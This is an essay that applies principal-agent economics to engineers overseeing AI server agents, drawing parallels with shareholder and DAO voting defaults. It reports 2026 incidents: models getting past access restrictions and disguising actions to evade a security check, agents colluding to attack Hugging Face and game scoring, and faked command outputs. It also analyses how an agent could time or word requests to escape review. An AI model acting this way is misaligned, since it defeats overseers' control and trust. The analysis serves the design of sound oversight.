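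Orzach and Quist dispute that interference always discourages people. Their example is Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one, and whose designers often said his interventions motivated them. In their model, the agent finds an idea and the principal investigates whether it is good. Suppose an idea has an 80% chance of being worth +1 to both and a 20% chance of being worth −2 to both. Without an investigation, finding an idea is worth 0.4 to the agent on average. If the principal detects and rejects half of the bad ideas, it is worth 0.6, so the agent has more reason to look for one. The investigation motivates the agent only if their interests are close enough that the ideas the principal rejects would mostly have hurt the agent too.

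Both arguments depend on an agent whose effort responds to the way his boss treats him. An AI agent's effort depends mainly on its training and on how much computation it may use, and a deployed model's training usually doesn't change when an engineer refuses a request. To see what follows, we can fix e at 1, so that the agent always has a proposal. The principal's best choice is then E = (1 − a)/2, and her payoff is:

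a + (1 − a)²/4

At a = 0.5, she looks 25% of the time and gets 0.56. If she never looks, she gets 0.50, so the promise that gained her 0.06 with an employee now loses her 0.06. Overloading her doesn't help either. With ten such agents, she would look at only 2.5% of each one's proposals and get 0.51 per agent, barely more than the 0.50 from ignoring them all.

A developer could undo this by training later versions of the agent on the engineer's answers. If her refusals count against the agent, it may learn to propose less or propose whatever she tends to approve. But within one deployment, a company has little reason to think that inattention makes its agent work harder.

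Overestimating congruence lowers the principal's payoff only slightly in this version of the model, because a bad proposal is useless but not harmful. If she believes a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she looks 5% of the time instead of 25% and gets 0.52 instead of 0.56.

### When a bad proposal does damage

On the servers, a bad proposal can do real harm. Suppose it costs the principal L, where before it was worth nothing. Approving unread is then worth aB − (1 − a)L on average, which is positive only if:

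a > L/(B + L)

If a bad proposal does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the principal should refuse any proposal she hasn't examined when a, the probability that it is good, is below 0.9. The same condition applies to letting silence mean "proceed", with 1 − a as the probability of harm.

The possibility of damage also changes how much attention she should pay. The table keeps B at 1, her cost at E² and e at 1:

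| Congruence (a) | Best attention if bad proposals are useless | Best attention if they cost 9 | Unread proposals, if bad ones cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% | Refuse |
| 0.90 | 5% | 50% | No difference |
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 25% | Approve |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 5% | Approve |

At a = 0.95 she should examine proposals ten times as often as when bad ones were harmless. Overestimating congruence also lowers her payoff much more than it did then. If she believes that a is 0.95 when it is 0.5, she examines a quarter of the proposals, approves the rest unread and gets −2.81, instead of the +0.25 she would get with the right belief.

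Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal can protect herself without learning everything. Some information is *hard*, meaning that she can verify it once she has it. Even if she can't tell which project is best for her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces hard information that rules out the damaging ones. For the server agent, the company could require proof that another copy of the files exists before anyone may approve a deletion. This excludes the worst outcome, so L is small again and an approval given without much thought does less damage.

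### Delegation or communication

A principal who knows less than her agent can let the agent decide, or ask what the agent knows and then decide herself. Dessein (2002) compared these options for an agent who already has the relevant information. Orzach and Quist cite that paper as one of several in which delegation can lead agents to communicate more accurately.

An example, not Dessein's own, shows why asking can work badly. Suppose the best number of days to keep a server's logs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 60, and only the agent can tell what it is. The agent's training favours free disk space, so it always prefers a number 5 days lower than the company does. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number chosen and the number it prefers.

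If the agent decides, the logs disappear 5 days too early every time. If the company asks for the number and decides itself, it will add 5 to any answer it believes. An agent that anticipates this will lower its answer further, so no exact figure can be trusted. The only useful messages left are "less than 40 days" and "more than 40 days". The company responds by keeping 20 or 50 days of logs, and its typical error is 10 days. (At exactly 40 the agent's preferred number is 35, which is as far from 20 as from 50, so it has no reason to lie about which side it is on.)

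| Difference between their preferred numbers | Typical error if the agent decides | Typical error if the company asks and then decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 10 days | 10 days | 13 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 17 days |

In the last row, the company can't learn anything from the agent's answer, so it always keeps 30 days of logs. Delegation is better as long as their preferences differ by less than about 17 days. A company that makes every decision itself because the agent's interests differ slightly may therefore do worse than if it had let the agent decide.

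But this comparison assumes that nobody can check what the agent reports. Software can often read the same facts, such as when someone last opened each log, from the servers. When it can, the company doesn't have to choose between a biased decision and a vague answer.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when a subordinate would help his boss become better informed. Let β, the counterpart of a, be the share of b that the agent gets on average when the principal picks her favourite project. If the principal learns the payoffs, the agent gets βb. If she doesn't, he gets b whenever he has a proposal, which happens with probability e, so he expects eb. He therefore gains from informing her only if β is greater than e. An employee who often has no proposal can benefit from a well-informed boss, but a capable AI agent that almost always has one (e is close to 1) gains only if its interests are almost identical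 to the principal's. The company should therefore rely less on a more capable agent for the evidence that the engineer uses to judge its requests.

In an arrangement between approval and delegation, the agent acts without asking, but the principal can reverse the action afterwards, as the engineer can with routine updates the next morning. Reversing an action has some downside for the principal, so she overrules the agent only when letting the action stand would be worse for her.

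### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* builds on the off-switch game. In each round, an existing AI system proposes an action, and a control layer on top of it chooses "play" (act alone) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses "trust" or "oversee" without seeing the control layer's choice.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
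| AI asks | The action goes ahead | The human can allow it, replace it or shut the system down |

When the AI asks and the human trusts, the action goes ahead as if the AI hadn't asked, which is rubber-stamping. When the AI plays, meaning it acts without asking, the human can't stop it even if she is watching. The paper includes this rule to represent settings where stepping in is impossible or impractical. A company can avoid this limitation by having separate software block any action that lacks a required approval.

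Under the main theorem, if an AI becomes better off by acting alone at a point where it used to ask the human, the change can't make the human worse off. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a *potential game*, meaning that when one player changes its own behaviour, a shared quantity, Φ, rises or falls by exactly as much as that player gains or loses. The human's total value is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on what the AI does. The second, called the "ask-burden" assumption, is that this remainder doesn't fall when the AI stops asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being consulted.

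If the AI gains by acting alone, neither Φ nor the remainder has fallen, so their sum, which is the human's value, can't have fallen.

The assumptions do most of the work, since they already require the AI's gains to move with the human's. The paper treats them as a specification that the designer has to meet. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, which consists of a penalty for any unsafe action and small costs for asking and for overseeing. For an AI with interests of its own, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee. If each player's reward also has a private part of at most κ per round, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the human can lose up to:

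4κ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, that is 40. In the paper's first experiment, the penalty was 0.1 for asking and 50 for an unsafe action, so a private interest no larger than the penalty for one request could permit a loss almost as large as the penalty for an unsafe action.

That experiment used a small simulated world in which a route the AI had learned now led through lava. Both players learned separately from the shared reward. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the AI ended up asking in about 28% of rounds, as often as the human player oversaw. The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handled tools such as email, payments and smart locks, with instructions that left out something important. After training on 114 of them, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones in the other 30, and the human player oversaw at 99.8% and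 2.7%.

The "human" in the second experiment was also a language model, trained on the same reward as the AI. The results show that two learning programs can coordinate on when to ask and when to look. They aren't evidence that an engineer would look at 99.8% of the risky requests. The paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

In the game, an agent can also learn not to ask when its overseer is absent. In one risky round with the penalties from the first experiment, the AI and the human lose 0.2 between them if the AI asks and the human oversees, but they lose 50 if the AI plays and the human trusts. Neither can reduce that larger loss alone, because asking a human who always trusts only adds 0.1 to it, and so does overseeing an AI that always plays. The paper proves that a safe arrangement exists, but this unsafe one is also stable.

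The AI gains by asking even if the human rarely oversees, as long as the probability of oversight is above 0.1/50, or 0.2%. This holds only because the penalty of 50 also counts against the AI. If the AI's own objective leaves out the damage to the company, it has no reason to ask, however often the human oversees, and the company has to enforce the requirement from outside.

### What agents did in 2026

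OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it was told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and published its results there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user in its comments that this was to get round the check.

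OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reads the whole run and can halt it, and then restored limited access. By its own account, it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since then. The company also notes that every step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. An engineer who receives requests one at a time could approve each one and still miss the problem.

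METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much larger incident at OpenAI. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but joined because they expected it to help the group. They were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could make it accept false solutions.

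The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. The finding that many agents knowingly exceeded their authority is well supported. But one incident can't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, and this one occurred during an unusual test in which the agents' task was to break into software.

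The incident suggests that congruence between an agent's interests and its principal's depends partly on the task. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake by the people who built the test. When a task has an honest solution, finding it serves both the agent's score and the developer's purpose, but on an impossible task the agent can only score by cheating.

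The server agent could face the same conflict if the company told it to free 50 gigabytes when only 30 gigabytes of files were safe to delete. Its congruence, which the company had measured at 0.95 on ordinary nights, might then drop to 0.5 while the engineer was still approving three-quarters of its requests without reading them.

### A different goal or an honest mistake

The company needs to know why the agent deletes the invoices, because the remedy depends on the cause. Better information helps if the agent failed to detect the invoices, but it won't stop an agent that deletes them because its objective rewards free space.

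OpenAI describes examples of both. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour within bounds for longer. This forgetting looks like a mistake. So does a later case in which the model, faced with many frozen processes, tried to end every process it had permission to end, though the command timed out before it ran. Getting round the security check is different, because the model recognised the restriction and worked to defeat it. The GitHub submission falls in between. The two sets of instructions conflicted, so the model may have misjudged which applied, but that doesn't explain why it spent an hour getting past the restrictions.

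An agent's goal can also differ from the company's without any hostility towards people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mostly trying to fool the scoring software, but the attack still happened.

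If an agent's own record mentions a limit and then describes a way round it, the agent did not simply overlook the limit. But a record without such a passage doesn't prove the agent innocent. METR found that agents had planted false command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. Those it noticed were small tests, and it couldn't rule out having missed others.

The timing of harmful actions can also help distinguish mistakes from a different goal. Mistakes should be about equally common whether or not anyone is watching, whereas an agent with a different goal may save its harmful actions for when nobody is. The company could pick nights at random, tell the agent on some of them that a person will review every action, and then check every action from all the chosen nights. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% harmful when watched to 2% when unwatched, it would need about 2,300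 actions of each kind, or 12 nights of each. Checking all 4,600 or so would take about 230 hours at three minutes each. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out a different goal, since some agents pursue theirs just as openly when watched.

### How a differing interest corrupts a default rule

Under the earlier rule, the agent treats silence as permission to proceed if the action's average value is positive. The agent often estimates that value, words the request and decides when to send it. If its interests differ from the principal's, they can distort all three.

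Slightly understating the chance of harm can be enough to let an action go ahead without approval. With a 1% chance of harm, the routine update was worth about −$5, so the agent should stop if no one replied. If the agent reports a chance of 0.5%, the update appears to be worth +$10, and the agent proceeds without a reply. The company would need to check about 1,600 updates to tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence, so it could take a long time to notice. It should therefore base its estimate of the chance of harm on actions that someone has examined without the agent's help.

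The wording of a request affects whether the engineer looks further. "Remove old temporary files" and "delete a folder nobody has backed up" can describe the same action, and an agent whose objective rewards approvals has a reason to use the first. Separate software should add the facts the engineer needs, as with the completeness check described earlier, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit those facts.

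The timing of requests can matter even more. Suppose the engineer reviews 90% of requests before midnight and 10% after, and recognises 80% of the harmful ones she reviews. If half of the requests arrive in each period and the harmful ones are random mistakes, she catches 40% of them. If the agent sends its harmful requests only after midnight, she catches 8%, although she still reviews half of all requests. An agent could get a similar result by sending dozens of harmless requests first, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

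Urgency has the same effect on an overseer who behaves perfectly rationally. Aghion and Tirole analyse a project that earns money every minute until a fixed end, so each minute of checking costs some of that income. Let T be the number of minutes left and λ the principal's chance of learning the payoffs in the first minute of checking. If we ignore interest, she should approve without looking when:

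a/(1 − a) ≥ λT

Suppose the agent proposes extra capacity for an online sale, and λ is 10%. With an hour left, the engineer should approve the proposal without reading it only if the agent's congruence, a, is at least 0.86. With ten minutes left, 0.5 is enough. An agent with a congruence of 0.7 can therefore avoid a check by waiting until the sale is nearly over. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent with a good project has no reason to wait, so a late proposal could be a sign of a bad project and deserve more attention. They do not analyze this idea formally.

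If the agent also sets the deadline for objections, it can make silence almost certain. In one exchange METR describes, an agent proposed a risky step to other agents and said it would go ahead unless one of them vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, received no veto and went ahead. An engineer given 40 seconds to object at 2:40 in the morning would have had no better chance of stopping it.

The company, not the agent, should therefore set the minimum notice for each kind of action. Requests that aren't urgent can go into a queue, with separate software releasing them at random times so that the agent can't choose when the engineer sees them. If an urgent request arrives later than it needed to, the agent should treat silence as an instruction to stop, unless stopping would clearly do more harm.

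The loss in the formula, L, also needs to be larger when the agent's interests may differ from the company's. For honest mistakes, which vary in severity, the company can use the average loss. An agent with a goal of its own may choose the most damaging version of an action, so L should be the worst loss that the action's permissions allow. Restarting a crashed program gained $30 if it worked and lost $50 if it went wrong, which requires a congruence of only 63%. If a badly timed restart could cost $500, the required congruence is 94%. Deleting backups saves $40 but can cost $100,000, so it requires 99.96%, and the company has no realistic way to establish that an agent meets that threshold.

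## Shareholders and token holders who do not vote

The company in the server example decides for itself what happens when its engineer doesn't answer. In a listed company, the shareholders are the principal, and the directors and managers are their agent. Yet the board can help write the rule for shareholders who don't vote, and it often benefits when they don't.

### Why a small owner doesn't vote

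Economists speak of *rational apathy* when people ignore a decision because taking part would cost them more than they can expect to gain. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, apply a formula from political science to shareholders:

U = P × B − C + D

P is the probability that a shareholder's vote changes the result, B is what she gains if her side wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself. She votes if U is positive.

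The median account in the data holds 0.13 millionths of a company. If a proposal would raise the company's value by $1 billion, the account's owner would gain $130. Even if she had a generous 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, her vote would be worth 13 cents to her, while spending ten minutes reading the documents would cost her $5 if her time is worth $30 an hour.

Brav and colleagues used records from Broadridge, a company that handles shareholder voting for brokers. The records cover 17,937 meetings of 6,782 US companies from 2015 to 2017 and 46 million accounts of retail investors (people who invest for themselves), including accounts that did not vote. Retail investors owned 26% of the average company and voted 32% of their shares. Only 11% of retail accounts voted, a lower figure because large holders vote more often than small ones. Turnout among all investors was 79%, largely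 because many institutions are effectively obliged to vote.

The researchers compared accounts at the same meeting, and the same account across different companies. At a given meeting, an account with twice the stake of another was 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote, compared with average turnout of about 9%. People also voted more at companies that were doing badly. Both results fit the formula, although such comparisons can't rule out every other explanation. D seems to matter too, since some people vote with stakes far too small to affect the outcome, and shareholders vote more in counties with higher turnout in political elections.

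Unlike a small shareholder, the engineer can always stop the action by refusing, so P is 1. But most of the benefit goes to the company. If a backup deletion has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, a careful review is worth up to $2,000 to the company. If the engineer bears a thousandth of that loss, the review is worth up to $2 to her but costs $3 of her time.

### Four rules for unvoted shares

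Suppose a company has 100 million shares. On a proposal from the board, holders of 33 million shares vote for, holders of 37 million vote against, and holders of 30 million stay silent. The result depends on what the company does with the silent shares:

| Rule | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them uncounted | 33 | 37 | Fails with 47% |
| Let brokers vote them, all with the board | 63 | 37 | Passes with 63% |
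| Split them in proportion to the votes cast | 47 | 53 | Fails with 47% |
| Follow standing instructions to support the board, which cover a fifth of them | 39 | 37 | Passes with 51% |

If silent shares are not counted, the shareholders who vote make the decision, and in the US these are mostly institutions. Brav and colleagues recalculated past votes without any retail votes, leaving out director elections and routine business. They found that 122 proposals that had passed would have failed and 39 that had failed would have passed. Some decisions need a majority of all the company's shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

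Most small investors hold their shares through a broker. Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange lets a broker vote a client's shares on "routine" matters if the client sends no instructions. Until 2010 these included uncontested elections of directors. Brokers usually sided with management, so a director could survive a campaign against him on the votes of shares whose owners had sent no instructions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved a change in 2009 that stopped brokers from voting these shares in director elections, and Congress extended the ban to votes on executive pay in 2010. Routine matters now consist mainly of approving the auditor and adjourning the meeting.

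At the oil company ExxonMobil's annual meeting, brokers voted about 480 million shares on the auditor but could not vote them on any other item (*Form 8-K*, 2026). Kastiel and Nili found in 2016 that, across US companies, the share of missing votes rises by ten percentage points when brokers may not vote on behalf of shareholders who do not.

Proportional voting counts silent holders' shares as if they had split the same way as the votes cast. US law prescribes a version of it for some funds that own shares in other funds, and some brokers have used it for clients who send no instructions. It can't change which side has more votes, but it helps a proposal that needs a majority of all shares. At a company with 100 million shares, such a proposal fails if it gets 40 million votes for and 30 million against, because it has the support of 40% of all shares. If the company splits the 30 million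 silent shares in the same ratio, support rises to 57% and the proposal passes.

Proportional voting assumes that holders who don't vote would vote like those who do, which is doubtful. Brav and colleagues found that when people who seldom vote do vote, they are far more likely than frequent voters to support proposals from other shareholders. Small holders also differ from large ones. Of the retail shares voted at annual meetings, 76% were voted with management on every item, but only 58% of the accounts that voted supported management on every item. A proportional rule based on shares would therefore cast small holders' missing votes according to the opinions of large ones.

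Shareholder votes are weak evidence of how well anyone reviews a proposal, because there is rarely a correct answer to check a vote against. They are much better evidence of who benefits from a particular rule for how to treat shareholders who do not vote.

### ExxonMobil's standing instructions

A shareholder gives a standing instruction once, and it applies to every later vote until she cancels it. The SEC asked for opinions on the idea in 2010, according to the law firm Skadden. ExxonMobil introduced a standing-instruction programme for retail shareholders in September 2025.

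Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025) describes ExxonMobil's program. A shareholder signs up before the company files the final documents for a meeting. She can tell the company to vote her shares as the board recommends on everything, or on everything except contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or divestiture that needs shareholder approval. The company votes her shares on the day it files the documents. She still receives the documents, along with reminders that she has signed up, and can override the instruction by voting in the usual way.

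The shareholder can also leave the programme at no cost. But Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) notes that a company may keep her enrolled for a meeting whose documents it has already filed, as long as she can still override her vote.

SEC rules normally limit a proxy, the authority to vote someone else's shares, to the next meeting. ExxonMobil argued that its programme complied because shareholders could override their instruction for any meeting. On 15 September 2025, SEC staff replied in a "no-action letter" that they would not recommend enforcement if the company ran the programme as described. Such a letter states the staff's intentions but doesn't bind a court.

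Gibson Dunn expects many companies to copy the programme. It says standing instructions can help a company reach the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, offset the votes of institutions that follow outside advisers, and make up for the votes that brokers may no longer cast. A board that adopts such a programme can thus recover some of the support it lost when regulators narrowed the broker rule.

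Within weeks, two shareholder groups asked the SEC to withdraw its letter. According to As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025), the programme breaks the rule on how long a proxy can last. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* objects more generally that people who give a standing instruction may stop following the company and not know what is on the agenda.

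New York City's Comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, objected that every option in ExxonMobil's retail voting programme supports the board. He called the programme "robo-voting" and proposed that ExxonMobil offer "multiple independent options". *ExxonMobil's Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (Wilson, 2026) reports the company's reply that robo-voting properly means institutions outsourcing their clients' votes to a third party with no duty to those clients. The company also claimed that further options would conflict with state law and the board's duties, making the proposal "unworkable and illegal".

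Wilson, who is critical of ExxonMobil, reports that more than 100,000 shareholders with over 3% of the shares had signed up by 1 March 2026. The annual meeting on 27 May was the first big test. The board wanted to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where it is harder for shareholders to sue directors. The board also opposed the Comptroller's proposal.

| Item at the 2026 meeting | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support |
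|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Texas | 2,216 | 897 | 71.2% |
| More options in the voting programme | 710 | 2,305 | 23.5% |

The programme probably didn't decide either result. Three per cent of the shares is about 124 million. Even if all of those had voted for the move to Texas, switching them to votes against would have left support at about 67%. Without those shares, support for the Comptroller's proposal would have been just under 25%. More people may have signed up after 1 March. The published counts don't separate enrolled shares from others, so they don't show how many shareholders used the override.

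The programme could influence votes much more if it grows. Holders of about 24% of ExxonMobil's shares did not vote on the move to Texas. If they all signed up for the full option and never overrode it, the board would need only about a third of the remaining shares to reach a majority of all shares. Such a rule can also make the programme itself harder to change. When the Comptroller proposed changing it, anyone who had signed up and did nothing was counted as voting against the proposal.

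Supporters reply that the old rule favoured somebody too. The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE, 2026) welcomed the result as a defeat for the advisers who guide institutions' votes and who, it said, had "long counted on retail silence". The exchange has an interest in companies moving to Texas, but its point is fair. Shareholders also join the programme by choice, and most retail votes already go to management. ExxonMobil's critics can fairly object to the options offered, because a shareholder who wants to follow an independent adviser, or to oppose the board after a bad year, can't give that as a standing instruction.

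A police pension fund has challenged the programme in a proposed class action. *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that a federal judge in New Jersey transferred the case to Texas on 25 August 2026 because it had too little connection with New Jersey. The judge did not rule on whether the programme is lawful.

A company that buys an AI agent to manage its servers may be given a similar set of options. If the agent's developer offers "approve everything" and "approve everything except deletions", the engineer overseeing the agent can only choose how much to approve. The company could add its own options, such as "refuse whatever I haven't answered" or "follow the security team's list", and use separate software to apply them.

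### Pension savers who keep the default

The right to override an instruction protects people only if they use it. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large US company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Employees had previously needed to sign up, but the company began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund. The plan's economic terms stayed the same, which allowed a comparison of people hired before and after the change.

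Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees. But a large share of them kept the default contribution and fund, a combination very few people had picked when they had to choose for themselves. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. A shareholder could likewise take a default of "vote with the board" as a recommendation, particularly if the board wrote the form.

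The default helped people who would have saved nothing, but it led others to save less than they would have without it. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* notes that many employees missed part of the money their employer would have added. Suppose an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of her pay. An employee who earns $50,000 and stays at 3% receives $750 a year from the employer, instead of the $1,500 she would receive at 6%.

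Automatic enrolment can lower total savings. If 40% of employees would join on their own and save an average of 7%, the company's workforce saves 2.8% of its pay. If 85% join automatically and all stay at 3%, it saves 2.55%. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea, who report simulations in which automatic enrolment could leave total savings lower after only a few years.

In *For Better or For Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues found the same pattern at three large firms with automatic enrolment. Participation was above 85%, and many people stayed at a low default contribution rate.

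Software users don't always keep defaults. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to avoid some of its default prompts. A permission prompt is annoying every time it appears, whereas a poor savings rate does no harm that an employee notices right away. People are therefore probably most likely to keep a default that saves them effort now and causes harm later, such as "proceed if nobody answers".

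### How a small bloc can win

Low turnout reduces the share of votes needed to control an organisation. If a share t of all votes is cast, a bloc wins a simple majority when it holds more than t/2. With 30% turnout, a bloc holding 16% of all votes wins, because the other voters have only 14%. If turnout rose to 60% and everyone else opposed the bloc, it would have 27% of the votes cast and lose.

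Low turnout has been a particular problem for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage software and money on a blockchain. Token holders vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token, and a program carries out whatever passes. Anyone can buy tokens on the open market, and many holders bought theirs as an investment.

Compound is a DAO that runs a lending service. In July 2024 its members voted on Proposal 289, which would move 499,000 COMP tokens, then worth about $24 million, from its treasury into an investment scheme. A group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known as Humpy, proposed the transfer and controlled the scheme. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the group had bought enough tokens to help pass the proposal.

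The vote ended on Sunday 28 July with 682,191 tokens for and 633,636 against, from only 57 addresses, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. COMP has a total supply of 10 million, so holders voted with about 13% of it, and less than 7% was enough to pass the proposal. The losing side lost by about 49,000 tokens, or half a per cent of the supply.

Compound had a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a valid result. Figures in The Web3 Telegraph's *Compound Governance Showdown* imply that it was 400,000 tokens. A quorum of that size stops a handful of people from passing a proposal unnoticed, but this bloc was large enough to meet it alone.

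Compound's software makes a successful proposal wait before it takes effect. During the wait, other members proposed changes that would let them block it, and the two sides negotiated. According to Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product*, the Golden Boys agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for a new product that would pay income to token holders. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the online record of the vote, lists the proposal as cancelled, so the tokens apparently never left the treasury.

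Critics called the vote an attack, while the Golden Boys said they had acted openly and within the rules. The transfer was stopped by a delay and a few attentive people who had something to bargain with, not by the absent majority. The server agent's company can add a similar delay before irreversible actions, even approved ones. If the engineer approves a deletion at 2:40 and the agent carries it out at noon, a colleague has the morning to object.

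### Passing motions unless holders object

Lido, a DAO that runs a service for earning income on the cryptocurrency Ether, counts its members' silence as approval under a procedure called Easy Track. A motion passes after 72 hours unless holders of at least 0.5% of all LDO, Lido's voting token, object. That is 5 million of the 1 billion LDO in supply. Lido's *Easy Track Guide* recommends the procedure for routine proposals because members need to act only if they disagree.

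Several limits keep this from becoming a blank cheque:

- Only authorised addresses can start a motion, and these usually belong to committees that the DAO has set up for a particular job.
- No more than 20 motions can be open at once.
- Many of the payments have a cap for a fixed period.
- An emergency brake can suspend the whole procedure.

The design document, *LIP-3*, also protects objectors from later changes. Members can adjust the settings by an ordinary vote, but they can never raise the objection threshold above 5% of the supply or shorten the period below 48 hours. Without these limits, a group that benefits from silence could gradually make objecting impractical.

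Easy Track still depends on somebody reading the motions. If the holders who read them own 2% of the supply, a quarter of that stake (0.5% of the supply) can block a harmful motion. If they own only 0.4%, they can't block it even if they all object.

The caps also need defending, because each increase lets a committee spend more without anyone's explicit consent. In *Update Easy Track setup for Liquidity Observation Lab to align with EGG*, the Lido Ecosystem BORG Foundation proposed raising one committee's limit from 6,000 to 8,000 stETH (a token that represents Ether deposited with Lido) per six months, and adding a separate limit of $8 million in other tokens. The foundation explained that the committee had more approved work to pay for and that its budget would not change, which may well be right.

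A company could set this kind of cap on the expected harm from its agent's unanswered actions, which is more precise than limiting their number. On the earlier figures, restarting a program does $0.50 of harm on average and a routine update does $30. A nightly allowance of $100 would cover 200 unanswered restarts or three updates, after which the agent would have to hold further requests until morning.

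Lido has changed its ordinary votes to counter a tactic that resembles an agent's badly timed request. An attacker could wait until the last moment of a quiet vote, then cast enough tokens to pass a harmful proposal before anyone could react. Lido's *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* divides the five-day vote into 72 hours in which members can vote either way and 48 hours in which they can only object. Opponents therefore have two days to notice last-minute support and vote against the proposal.

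### AI delegates

Some blockchain developers want AI systems to vote on behalf of token holders who don't. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, described plans for AI delegates that would learn a member's preferences and vote for her. The delegates would start by giving advice, and people would keep the final say on major decisions such as large payments. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that a personal AI agent could infer its owner's votes from her writing, conversations and stated views. The agent would ask her when it was unsure how she would vote and rated the issue as important.

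A holder would receive fewer questions under Buterin's suggestion, but the agent would still have to decide what to do when she doesn't reply, as in the engineer's case. Abstaining is a reasonable default for a vote, since the agent couldn't determine her opinion.

*DAO-AI* (Capponi et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that read more than 3,000 past DAO proposals and decided how to vote on each. Its choices largely matched the actual results, which shows that an AI system can produce plausible votes. But those results came from the minority who voted. A delegate for passive holders should vote as those holders would after studying the question, and past results can't show whether it does. Agreement with past results also doesn't show that a delegate would have opposed something like Proposal 289, which passed.

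Delegates would also add fewer independent opinions than the higher turnout suggests. Suppose holders of 70% of the tokens use delegates built on the same AI model and the other 30% vote for themselves. If the model misjudges a proposal in the same way for all the holders who use it, that error decides the vote. The Golden Boys needed more than 633,636 votes to win, but an attacker facing these delegates might only have to find wording that gets the model to vote in favor. A company that has an AI delegate answer requests while its engineer sleeps takes the same risk, especially if the delegate and the server agent run on the same model.

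An organisation can test a delegate before giving it votes. It could choose 200 passive holders at random, pay them to study one proposal properly, and compare their votes with those the delegate would have cast for them. If the votes match in 160 cases, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 74% and 85%. The organisation should repeat the test on proposals that would benefit the delegate's supplier, because a bias on those proposals might not show up in an average over routine business.

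## Making sign-off a real review

Even if an AI delegate makes routine decisions, the company will want the engineer to approve some actions herself, such as permanently deleting backups. The company can change what she sees and has to do before she approves, how long she works, and who else reviews the request. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people who supervise AI agents at work. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, hospitals and airports.

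### Approving a plan

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, so they probably give plans more attention, though that attention doesn't always improve the plans.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking a trip. About half could edit the agent's plan before it started. On the three tasks where the plans were already perfect, editing lowered their average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Another plan combined two actions in one step, which led the agent to miss a payment. Only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit that plan got a correct result, compared with none of those who couldn't.

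Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The agent used GPT-3.5, an old model. A current agent would probably write better plans, so users would have fewer flaws to find and more good plans that their edits could make worse.

A sound plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. On one task, the agent often picked a trip that didn't match the instructions. Letting people step in during the work raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%.

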